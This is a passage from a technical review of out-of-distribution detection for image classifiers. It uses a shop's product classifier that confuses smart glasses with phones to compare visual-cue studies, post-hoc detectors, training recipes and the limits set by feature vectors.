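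| Share of original accuracy kept | Outline broken (3×3) | Parts broken too (6×6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

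The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when objects had no coherent outline, but lost almost three quarters of it when their parts were broken up too. It depended mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts rather than of the whole object. The smart glasses' outline is nothing like a phone's, but the rounded corners of their panels and the circle of their camera lens are much closer matches. If shape misleads the classifier, the cause is therefore more likely to be local shape than the overall outline.

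Modern training considerably reduced the dependence on local shape. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, came within a point of the human result on every measure except texture, where it was three points behind, and colour, where it was one and a half points behind. MobileNetV3, a much smaller network, depended on local shape even more than the basic ResNet-50 did. A shop that chose a small network to save computing costs might be more exposed to this kind of mistake.

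The study did not suppress the cues in the table equally. By its own measures, the 6×6 shuffle removed about 82% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter removed only about 48% of the texture. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Shuffling also creates straight edges that ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits reduce a cue without eliminating it and can leave artefacts. But their ranking also held when they suppressed two cues at once. Accuracy was highest with only shape left intact, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

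The ranking of visual cues changes with the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. The study included no collections of product photographs, so the ranking for a shop's classifier is unknown. Laptops, phones and tablets mostly have smooth surfaces in a few neutral colours, so a classifier for them probably relies more on local shape, but this would need testing.

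These results also don't show which cues are enough to make a network label smart glasses a "phone", because suppression tests which cues the network needs to recognise a known object. A network might need both a rounded corner and a camera lens to recognise a phone, in which case a corner alone would not mislead it.

### Novel objects that share features with known ones

Experiments on novel inputs are closer to the shop's problem. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, arranged categories in a tree and tested classifiers on novel categories at increasing distances from the known ones. Lang uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse very similar novel categories with known ones at high confidence. Distance in the tree is an imperfect guide to visual similarity, though. A product tree might file smart glasses under eyewear, several steps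 away from phones, even if the network extracts similar visual features from both.

In a simple example of this problem, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its feature vectors for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The overlap doesn't show which visual cues the network used, or how confident it was when it labelled a dog "cat". The cues could have been fur, ears, legs or indoor backgrounds, since all of these separate cats from airplanes and trucks and also appear in pictures of dogs.

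Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that texture alone can cause confident mistakes. They tested ImageNet-trained networks on pictures of stripes from a collection sorted by surface pattern rather than by object. The networks' confidence was as high on these pictures as on known ones, and detectors based on the logits did no better than guessing. Many striped surfaces have no outline resembling a known object's, but they do contain edges and curves, so local shape may still have contributed.

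In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), Oh, Shin and Kim looked inside a vision transformer to find what novel images have in common with the labels it gives them. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list is more likely than one in the original vector to stand for a single recognisable pattern. For every ImageNet category, they identified core features, the 5% of numbers with the highest average on that category's training images. Different categories shared almost no core features.

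They then examined iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals that the transformer had labelled "plant pot". These photographs activated the core features of plant pots, while the core features of rosehips stayed close to zero. The same pattern held on average across all the categories and on a second collection of novel images. Known images still activated their core features more strongly than the novel images did. By analogy, the smart glasses would activate some of the classifier's phone features, but more weakly than a real phone does.

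Oh and colleagues attribute the wrong label to the partial activation. That is plausible, but comparing activations can't establish it. The transformer computes its label from the same feature vector that the autoencoder rewrites, so any image labelled "plant pot" must have a feature vector that favours plant pots. Switching off the core features and checking whether the label changes would be a stronger test. The result also doesn't show which visual cue activated the features. A plant photographed on a patio might activate them because of its leaves, its surroundings or an actual pot.

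In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report cases that do not fit this account. One of their networks sorts endoscopy images into three classes, each a healthy landmark of the digestive tract, and the novel images come from five other categories. They searched for novel images that the network labelled with high confidence even though the features of that label were barely active. A clinician, who did not know which images were novel, picked them out because the usual visible signs were missing.

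These images were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. The autoencoder may also have missed the features the classifier used. The endoscopy network was trained on only 2,400 images, and Chhetri and colleagues suspect that this limited the quality of the features it extracted. Confidence was a poor guide on this task, where softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 51%, compared with 92% on a collection of tissue images. A classifier could therefore be confident that smart glasses are a phone because of a visual cue that people wouldn't list as a feature of phones.

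The background of a picture may be one cue behind confident mistakes. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) used CLIP to compare pictures with short descriptions such as "four wheels". In one example, CLIP labels a distant sailboat "airplane", and the descriptions that match the picture best belong to airplanes and birds. The researchers attribute the mistake to the boat's resemblance to an airplane and to the water, which looks like sky. They attribute another mistake, a ship labeled "automobile", to a road in the picture. These explanations rest on the matching scores for two individual pictures, and nobody tested them by altering the water or removing the road. Both objects also belong to known categories rather than new ones.

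A white studio background could affect the smart glasses similarly, but probably less. Sky is evidence for "airplane" over most other labels, whereas sellers photograph laptops, phones and tablets against the same white. A background that raises all three logits equally leaves the softmax confidence unchanged, as the subtraction example showed. It would push the classifier towards "phone" only if phone listings in the training set had whiter or emptier backgrounds than the others. The background could still affect a detector that uses the feature vector or the overall level of the logits.

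### Similar colours that are easier to detect

So far, resemblance has made novel objects harder to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found an exception. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks, and then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink on the skin. The lesions were reddish brown. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the training clusters, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions. (The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.)

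Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors, and most got worse when the colour of an unfamiliar mark differed from that of the region the network relied on. Photographs with red marks might also differ in other ways from those with black marks, so the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of the pictures. They turned reddish charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, while keeping the texture the same.

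Mahalanobis distance increases little when an image departs from the training images in a direction of the feature space where they already vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues' proposed explanation is that differences in colour tend to lie along such directions. Phones come in many colours, so by the same logic a pair of bright red frames might barely raise the distance score of the smart glasses. Detectors based on confidence were less sensitive to colour than those based on features from the hidden layers.

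This doesn't contradict the familiarity trap, because the task is different. Most of these tests are examples of covariate shift, since a lesion with an ink mark added still has a correct label, whereas smart glasses replace the known object entirely. The only tests with new categories used ink on metal nuts and pills, with 16 and 18 novel images respectively. Anthony and colleagues also varied only colour. Still, their results show that overall similarity to the training data is too crude to predict whether a particular detector will flag an image.

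### Missing features and unfamiliar ones

To explain why detectors miss some novel objects, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's logits respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, a photograph of a forest gets a low score because it contains no screen, lens or keyboard, and the trees themselves have no effect. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists softmax confidence among these familiarity-based scores.

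Suppose one detector counts how many of ten familiar features a photograph contains, and another also subtracts a point for every unfamiliar feature.

| Photograph | Familiar features | Unfamiliar features | Familiarity only | Familiar minus unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phone | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Phone half out of the frame | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Smart glasses | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Forest | 1 | 6 | 1 | −5 |

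The first detector rejects the forest easily, but it gives the smart glasses a higher score than the badly framed phone. Any threshold that accepts this phone also accepts the glasses. The second detector can separate them because the arms and nose pads lower the glasses' score. An ordinary classifier has no obvious way to compute the second score. Its training images contain only known products, so training doesn't push it to learn features for spectacle arms.

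Dietterich and Guyer draw the same conclusion about photographs that contain both a familiar object and a novel one. The familiar object keeps the score high, so the detector misses the novel one. An example would be a listing that shows smart glasses next to the phone they connect to. The hypothesis predicts the same failure for the smart glasses alone, because they combine familiar and novel features in one object. Adding more unfamiliar parts would not help the detector unless they covered up familiar ones.

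Part of the evidence is that novel images tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms, or lengths. This agrees with the explanation by Pearce and colleagues, in which an image with few of the learned features has a shorter feature vector and gets lower confidence. The weaker core features that Oh and colleagues measured also fit, but they support only half of the hypothesis. Their autoencoder learned its features from ImageNet training images, so none were dedicated to patterns that occur only in novel images. It could show that plant-pot features were weak, but not whether the transformer also responded to something new.

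*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that some information about novelty reaches the feature vector but is lost afterwards. The final layer computes each class's logit by multiplying each number in the feature vector by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose one of these numbers responds to thin side arms and is 5.0 for the smart glasses. Arms don't help distinguish phones from tablets or laptops, so training may have left this feature with a weight of only 0.02 for "phone". The feature then adds just 0.1 to a phone logit of 6.0. A detector that uses only the logits has almost no chance of detecting the arms, but one that uses the feature vector might.

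Rabinowitz and colleagues' detector uses the features from both before and after this multiplication. They tested the two sets separately and found that both were essential to the improvement over earlier methods. They present their account as an alternative to relying on familiarity alone, since it also includes checking for features that a known object should lack.

Whether this would help with the smart glasses depends on what the network has learned before the final layer. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment had nearly the same feature vectors as the cats, so such a detector would have little information to tell them apart. A network trained only on laptops, phones and tablets might likewise have no feature for spectacle arms. One pretrained on a thousand categories is more likely to have one, because it had to distinguish many more kinds of object.

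### A test for the smart glasses

The shop would need to experiment on its own classifier to find out which cue is responsible. ImageNet networks must distinguish 118 breeds of dog, and Hermann and colleagues consider whether the similar shapes of some breeds lead a network to rely on texture. A classifier with three kinds of device doesn't need to make such fine distinctions. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with the highest confidence, while a catalogue also contains odd angles, packaging, printed text and hands. The cat and dog pictures were only 32 pixels wide, too small to show a hinge clearly. None of these collections shows how often sellers will upload products that combine phone-like parts with unfamiliar ones.

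The experimenter would collect photographs of smart glasses that the classifier labels "phone", edit one cue at a time, and record how the logits change. A convenient measure is the phone lead, the phone logit minus the next highest logit, which was 4.3 for the original listing. The lead is more informative than softmax confidence, which hardly changes when it is close to 100%. The table shows the expected result if a single cue produced the whole lead.

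| Edit to the photograph | Whole outline | Rounded corners of the panels | Dark, glossy surface | Camera lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the glasses with flat grey | Lead stays | Mostly falls | Falls | Falls |
| Shuffle a 3×3 grid | Falls | Mostly stays | Stays | Stays |
| Shuffle a 6×6 grid | Falls | Falls | Stays | Falls if a cut crosses the lens |
| Make the panels pale and matte | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays |
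| Cover the panels with irregular patches | Mostly stays | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Cover the camera lens | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |

Under the second hypothesis, the phone's lead might not fall completely, because the grey silhouette keeps the outer corners of the glasses. Covering the hinges tests a different claim, that they raise the laptop logit. If they do, covering them should lower that logit and leave the phone's lead about the same. To test the background separately, the experimenter cuts out the glasses and places them on a wooden table or a grey sheet.

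A real classifier will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the experimenter should also edit cues in pairs. With the invented contributions from the start of this section, the lead falls from 4.3 to 2.3 when the panels are removed, to 2.7 when the camera lens is removed, and to 0.1 when both are removed. This would suggest that either cue can sustain the phone label without the other.

Every edit also makes the photograph less natural, and the lead could fall for that reason alone. To check for this, the experimenter should apply the same edits to real phones and cover patches of equal size elsewhere on the glasses. If covering an empty piece of background lowers the lead as much as covering the camera lens, the lens has no special effect on the lead. Repeating the test on several networks trained from different random starting points would show whether the result depends on one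 training run.

Removing cues shows what the phone label depends on in these photographs. To test whether a cue is enough to produce the label, the experimenter has to add it to a different object. For example, the experimenter could paste a camera lens, a dark panel with rounded corners, or both onto a picture of a white mug. If the phone logit rises with the panel but not with a sharp-cornered rectangle of the same size and colour, the rounded corners explain the rise. If it rises equally with both shapes, the dark surface is a better explanation.

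Testing the familiarity hypothesis requires measuring the detector score as well as the label. An experimenter could add spectacle arms to the sides of real phones in photographs, without covering any part of the phone. If the score falls only when familiar features are missing, it should stay almost as high. A large drop would count against the hypothesis, provided that adding a familiar accessory of the same size, such as a charging cable that often appears in the training photographs, causes a much smaller drop.

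## Detectors that read a trained classifier's outputs and features

A shop can add a post-hoc detector to its classifier without retraining the classifier. The detector computes a score from numbers the trained network already produces, mainly the logits and the feature vector. The shop sets a threshold for the score using photographs of known products that it kept out of training. Researchers have proposed dozens of these detectors, usually to fix a fault in an earlier one.

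### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is softmax confidence, max_k p_k. It ignores the overall level of the logits, and it also drops when two known categories compete for the same item. Hendrycks and co-authors proposed using the largest logit instead:

maximum logit = max_k z_k

Liu and co-authors (2020) proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits:

energy score = log [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

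Many papers reverse the sign, so known items have low energy, but here a higher score means a more familiar item. The logits in the table are invented.

| Photograph | Phone | Tablet | Laptop | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real phone | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 99.99% | 12.0 |
| Large phone, size unclear | 12.0 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 55.0% | 12.6 |
| Smart glasses, second photo | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98.5% | 6.5 |
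| Smart glasses, third photo | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.98% | 11.0 |

A softmax threshold of 0.95 accepts both the real phone and the second photo of the smart glasses, and it rejects the large phone. An energy threshold of 9 classifies all three correctly. It accepts the large phone because its logits for two known labels are both high, and it rejects the glasses because their logits are lower overall.

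Suppose the seller uploads a third photo, a close-up in which the camera lens and one dark panel fill most of the frame. The phone logit rises to 11, the energy score is 11.0, and the glasses pass. A threshold of 11.5 would reject them, but it would also reject every real phone that scores below 11.5. The energy score works only when new products have lower logits than known ones.

The three scores are closely related. Softmax confidence is exp(maximum logit) divided by the sum inside the energy score, so taking logarithms gives

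energy score = maximum logit − log(softmax confidence)

With K categories, confidence is never below 1/K, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K. This limit is 1.1 for the shop's three categories, which makes the two scores nearly interchangeable there, but it rises to 6.9 for a thousand categories.

Using the level of the logits helps less in practice than the example suggests. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the known data and three collections of novel images. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for softmax confidence and was still above 60% for both the maximum logit and the energy score.

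ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps softmax but changes what goes into it.

1. Divide the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and compute the softmax probabilities.
2. For each pixel value, find out whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the probability of the predicted label, and shift it by a small amount ε in that direction.
3. Run the altered photograph through the network, divide its logits by T, and use the largest probability as the score.

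In symbols, with ŷ as the predicted label,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_ŷ(x; T)), and score = max_k p_k(x′; T)

The high temperature is meant to fix saturation. Ordinary softmax confidence squeezes very different logits into a narrow range just below 100%. When T is large, the largest probability is approximately

(1/K) · [1 + (z_max − z_mean) / T]

so items rank by how far their top logit is above their average logit. Before any pixels change, this gap is 6.7 for the real phone, 3.3 for the second photo of the glasses and 6.3 for the third. The large phone gets only 3.7, because ODIN still depends on gaps between logits and two of its logits are high.

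Liang and colleagues found that the pixel shift tends to raise the score more for known images than for novel ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The shift requires extra passes through the network and a suitable value of ε. Liang and colleagues' large improvement in FPR95 came from the earlier test on cropped images, an easier task than separating smart glasses from phones.

### Distances between feature vectors

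A network can assign high confidence to a feature vector unlike any from training. Distance-based detectors look for such vectors directly. To set up the best-known one, which Lee and co-authors proposed in 2018, an engineer runs the training photographs through the network and averages the feature vectors of each category c to get μ_c. The engineer then estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread around their averages in each direction. A new photograph with feature vector h gets the score

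−min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category. The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where known items vary more. If phones have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 3 units from the average adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 36 in the second.

That weighting can make detection worse, because the unusual directions often aren't the ones that reveal new products. Li and colleagues took the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. With each step, the model described the known images less accurately, but detection of novel images improved. Describing phones more accurately therefore does not necessarily help a detector recognize smart glasses as new.

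Relative Mahalanobis distance (Ren and co-authors, 2021) tries to discount variation that has nothing to do with category. It subtracts the distance to a single average for the whole training set, using the covariance of the whole set:

score = −min_c [d_c(h) − d_0(h)]

Here d_c is the squared distance to category c, and d_0 is the squared distance to the overall average. If a feature vector is unusual in a general way, perhaps because of the lighting, both distances increase, so much of the effect cancels.

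Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version by Müller and Hein, rescales each feature vector h to length 1, giving h/‖h‖, before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. Suppose the average phone has the feature vector (4, 0), a very clear photo of a phone has (8, 0), and the smart glasses have (3, 1.5). If all directions count equally, the clear phone is 4.0 from the average and the glasses are only 1.8 from it, so the detector flags the wrong item. After rescaling, the clear phone is at distance 0 and the glasses are at 0.46. However, rescaling discards length, which can help identify novel images because their feature vectors are often shorter.

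All three versions assume that each category forms a single cluster. Photos of phones might form two, one for fronts and one for backs, with an empty region in between. The average phone would then lie in the empty region, and so would any smart glasses that the detector wrongly considers typical. The k-nearest-neighbour detector, which Sun and co-authors introduced in 2022, avoids this assumption by comparing the new item with individual training photos:

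score = −‖h/‖h‖ − t_k‖

where t_k is the k-th closest training vector after rescaling. Smart glasses in the empty region are far from every training photo, so they get a low score. Using a k above 1 also limits the damage from labelling errors. If one pair of smart glasses got into the training set as a phone, a detector with k = 1 would accept anything similar. The price is that the shop has to store and search its training vectors.

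### Editing the activations

The third photo of the glasses passed the energy test because its phone logit was high. Three detectors try to prevent this by editing the feature vector, which contains the activations of the last hidden layer, before the final layer computes the logits. They then usually compute the energy score from the new logits. In ordinary networks, novel images tend to have activations that are lower on average but more variable, so a few large ones can produce a high logit.

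ReAct (Sun and co-authors, 2021) limits every activation to a maximum c, such as the 90th percentile of the activations on training images:

h_j → min(h_j, c)

ASH (Djurisic and co-authors) sets a large share of the activations, the smallest ones, to zero. In one of its versions, it multiplies the rest by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations kept)

Xu and co-authors (2024) analyzed ASH, attributed its improvement to the rescaling, and found that removing activations was harmful. Their method, SCALE, therefore multiplies every activation by exp(r) and sets none to zero.

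Suppose the phone logit is the sum of six activations. In the table, ReAct uses a limit of 2.5, and the other two detectors compute r from the three largest activations.

| | Real phone | Smart glasses, third photo |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2.4, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.6 | 7.8, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Phone logit without editing | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Phone logit with ReAct | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Phone logit with ASH | 40.2 | 30.1 |
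| Phone logit with SCALE | 71.9 | 33.8 |

ReAct removes most of the one activation that gives the glasses a high logit and leaves the real phone's activations unchanged. For ASH and SCALE, r is 1.79 for the phone and 1.12 for the glasses, because the three largest activations make up a smaller share of the phone's total. Both methods therefore multiply the phone's activations by 6.0 and the glasses' by only 3.1.

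The example was built to suit these detectors. If the lens, the dark panel and the rounded corners each contributed a moderate activation, the glasses would have an even pattern like the phone's, and none of the three edits would help much.

### Adding a logit for the unexplained part

Detectors that use only the logits can miss features such as thin side arms, because the final layer may give them almost no weight. Distance-based detectors can use these features, but they don't account for how strongly the classifier favours a label. Virtual-logit matching, or ViM (Wang and co-authors, 2022), combines both kinds of information.

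It first finds the main directions in which the training vectors vary. The part of a new feature vector outside those directions is its residual h_res, and ViM converts the length of the residual into an extra logit:

v = α · ‖h_res‖

The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts v on the same scale as the real logits. The detector score is minus the softmax probability of the extra category:

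score = −exp(v) / [exp(v) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose α is 12. A real phone with a residual length of 0.9 has an extra logit of 10.8, which is below the phone's energy score of 12.0, so the extra category gets 23% of the probability. If the side arms give the third photo of the glasses a residual length of 1.3, its extra logit is 15.6 and the extra category gets 99%. The detector therefore rejects the glasses, even though their phone logit is 11.

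Li and colleagues questioned whether such combinations reliably help. They tested a simple one, the sum of normalised softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance scores. It improved detection of texture images for some networks, but had no clear advantage on photos of plants and animals or on a harder set of new categories. ViM didn't consistently beat the two single scores either. Combining scores helps when they fail on different items, but on near-OOD items they often fail together.

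### A common test

The papers that introduced these detectors used different networks and different novel images, so their published figures are hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, provides shared code and fixed sets of images for training, tuning and testing. Genç lists the novel image sets for three of its tests. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets show digits, house numbers, textures and places. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are the same. A 200-category version of ImageNet has two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far-OOD sets.

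OpenOOD also supplies novel images for choosing a detector's settings. They are separate from the test images, but for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the near-OOD test collections. A shop preparing for products that don't exist yet has no comparable images, so its settings will probably fit those products less well.

In the benchmark's ImageNet comparison, ASH improved on softmax confidence much less for near-OOD items than for far-OOD ones, so the shop should expect only a small gain on the smart glasses.

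### How the training recipe changes the ranking

Researchers have mostly developed post-hoc detectors on networks with basic training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. All the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet images. The differences included how the training images were altered, whether the networks learned by contrasting images before learning the labels, and whether training included images designed to fool them.

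The eight test collections fell into four groups. Two were the usual near and far images. The third contained handwritten digits and clothing, which look very different from ImageNet, and the fourth contained artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Some training recipes that made the classifier more accurate made detection much worse. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other techniques that discourage extreme predictions. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) for novel photos of plants and animals.

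| Training recipe | Classifier accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct clearly beat the maximum logit with basic training, but did worse than it with the TorchVision 2 recipe, accepting almost nine in ten novel images. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer recipes compressed the feature vectors, and that TorchVision 2 increased the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold. Known images no longer had the even activation pattern that ReAct depends on, and their maximum logits overlapped more with those of novel images.

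This may also partly explain the high error rates that Li and colleagues reported. Their average for the maximum logit was about twice the 30.62% measured here with basic training. But they also used other architectures and harder novel images, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

SCALE still had the best mean rank across all 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, a detector from 2020, came second at 6.54. It checks whether features in several layers occur together as they did on training images. SCALE's performance varied much more from network to network than GRAM's. GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.7 points below its result with basic training, probably because its statistics depend less on how large the activations are.

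Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to explain the differences in AUROC. The group of novel images explained 34%, the pairing of network and detector 21%, and the choice of detector alone 7%. A benchmark ranking is therefore a weak guide for a shop whose classifier was trained differently. The shop would learn more by testing several detectors on its own network. They tuned the detectors with both known and novel validation images, so a shop that has only images of known products to tune with might see even larger differences.

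The detectors also treated the classifier's own mistakes differently.

| AUROC | Softmax confidence | k-nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known images against novel ones | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Mislabelled known images against novel ones | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctly labelled against mislabelled known images | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

Softmax confidence often fails to distinguish a phone that the classifier mislabelled as a tablet from a new kind of product. GRAM separates new products from known ones equally well whether or not the classifier labelled the known ones correctly, but it can't find labelling mistakes at all. The confusion may not matter to a shop that wants a person to check both mislabelled phones and new products such as smart glasses, but it does matter to a shop that wants to know when to add a category.

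### Whether a better classifier is a better detector

In 2022, Vaze and co-authors reported a significant correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known categories and its ability to detect new ones. Their title asked whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need. If so, a shop could get better at detecting new kinds of product just by improving how accurately its classifier tells laptops, phones and tablets apart.

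The claim is plausible because a more accurate network may extract more detail from each photo. But Krumpl and colleagues point out that the study varied the architecture and covered only a few simple detectors. A larger network might be both more accurate and better at detection because of its size, so improving an existing network's accuracy by other means might not help.

With the architecture held fixed, detection tended to improve with accuracy only among the less accurate networks. For networks no more accurate than the basic ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Most of these networks had trained on images designed to fool them, which lowers accuracy. The correlation was −0.08 for the more accurate networks and 0.04 across all 56.

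Above the basic level, accuracy was only weakly related to detection, while the training recipe mattered a lot. The correlation of −0.08 is too weak to show that higher accuracy generally harms detection. A network trained with AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of each training image, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 89.7% across detectors and test collections. The CutMix network was one point more accurate, but its average AUROC was ten points lower, at 79.7%. Calibration predicted detection no better than accuracy did. Its overall correlation with detection was weak and came almost entirely from the networks trained on images designed to fool them.

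Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they did vary the architecture. Across 54 networks, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy at low and middle accuracy levels. On the harder of their two novel collections, AUROC varied more once accuracy reached about 75%, and the images used in earlier training mattered more. Some of the best networks had already trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains the supposedly novel categories, which explains part of their advantage.

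The claim by Vaze and co-authors therefore holds up best as advice against using a poor classifier. A shop whose network often confuses tablets with laptops has reason to expect better detection if it fixes that problem. Once the network is reasonably accurate, another percentage point of accuracy could come with better or worse detection, depending on how the shop gains it.

### Changing the training loss

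Logit normalisation is not a post-hoc method, but it changes the logits that many post-hoc detectors use. To stop training from reducing the loss by simply enlarging the logits, Wei and colleagues divide the list of logits z by its length before computing the loss:

loss = −log {exp[z_y / (τ‖z‖)] / Σ_k exp[z_k / (τ‖z‖)]}

Here y is the correct category and τ is a fixed temperature. Doubling every logit also doubles ‖z‖, so the loss stays the same, and training can reduce it only by changing the logits' direction. The temperature has to be small because, with three categories and τ = 1, even the best possible direction gives the correct category a probability of only 63%, so the loss would stay high even on photos the network classifies correctly. With τ = 0.1, the maximum probability is about 99.999%.

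Wei and colleagues reported large improvements over ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Small logits alone are not enough, however, because the training method must also leave a difference between known and novel images. In the ResNet-50 study, MixUp and CutMix also narrowed the range of maximum logits, but known and novel images became harder to separate.

Genç compared four more general training objectives on ResNet-18, a smaller network, with five training runs for each combination of objective and dataset. Cross-entropy is the usual loss. Prototype loss learns one central point per category and pulls the category's feature vectors towards it. Average precision loss trains the network to give a category's own images higher scores for that category than other images get. Triplet loss takes an image a, an image p of the same category and an image n of a different one, and minimises

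max[0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1]

where D is the squared distance between their feature vectors. The loss reaches zero once a is closer to p than to n by a margin of 1. The table gives classifier accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in that order, all in percent.

| Training objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
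| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss, and no alternative beat it by more than about 1.4 points. Prototype loss, which pulls each category into a tighter cluster, had a lower near-OOD AUROC than cross-entropy in all three tests, although tighter clusters might be expected to leave more room for novel items.

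The results also fit the weaker version of Vaze and co-authors' claim, because a large drop in accuracy came with much worse detection, though small differences in accuracy predicted little. Triplet loss gave the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the highest near-OOD AUROC, by a small margin. On ImageNet-200, its accuracy was more than 18 points below that of cross-entropy, and its near-OOD AUROC was nine points lower.

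The comparison can't show how much of this is due to the loss, because the detector score changed too. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training vector, and the others used softmax confidence or the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Genç presents the results as comparisons of these pairings of loss and score. On ImageNet-200, the triplet network's features were also much worse at classification, so its poor result there isn't evidence against nearest-neighbour detectors in general.

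### The limit set by the feature vector

Most of these detectors use only the feature vector or the logits, so they can't fully separate known and novel items whose feature vectors overlap. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much this limits detection.

One study used feature vectors from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. For each network and each of three collections of novel images, it trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, to separate the vectors of known images from those of novel ones. Unlike any post-hoc detector, the oracle had labelled examples of the exact kind of novelty it would be tested on. It still couldn't completely separate known from novel on held-out images from the harder collections.

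To see why this matters for every score based on the feature vector h, consider the best score anyone could compute from it. That is the likelihood ratio

p(h | known) / p(h | novel)

No other way of ranking feature vectors gives a higher AUROC than this ratio, but ranking by it still puts some items in the wrong order if known and novel items have overlapping feature vectors. Suppose 20% of smart glasses photos have feature vectors distributed exactly like those of known products, and the other 80% are perfectly separable from them. The best possible AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. This limit applies to energy, Mahalanobis distance, ReAct, ViM and any combination of them.

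The oracle only estimates the limit, because it separates the vectors with a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors have curved boundaries, so the experiment doesn't strictly prove that they can't beat the oracle. But when Li and colleagues ran six detectors on a wider set of networks, the best detector always did worse than the oracle. Even with their largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on the hardest novel collection.

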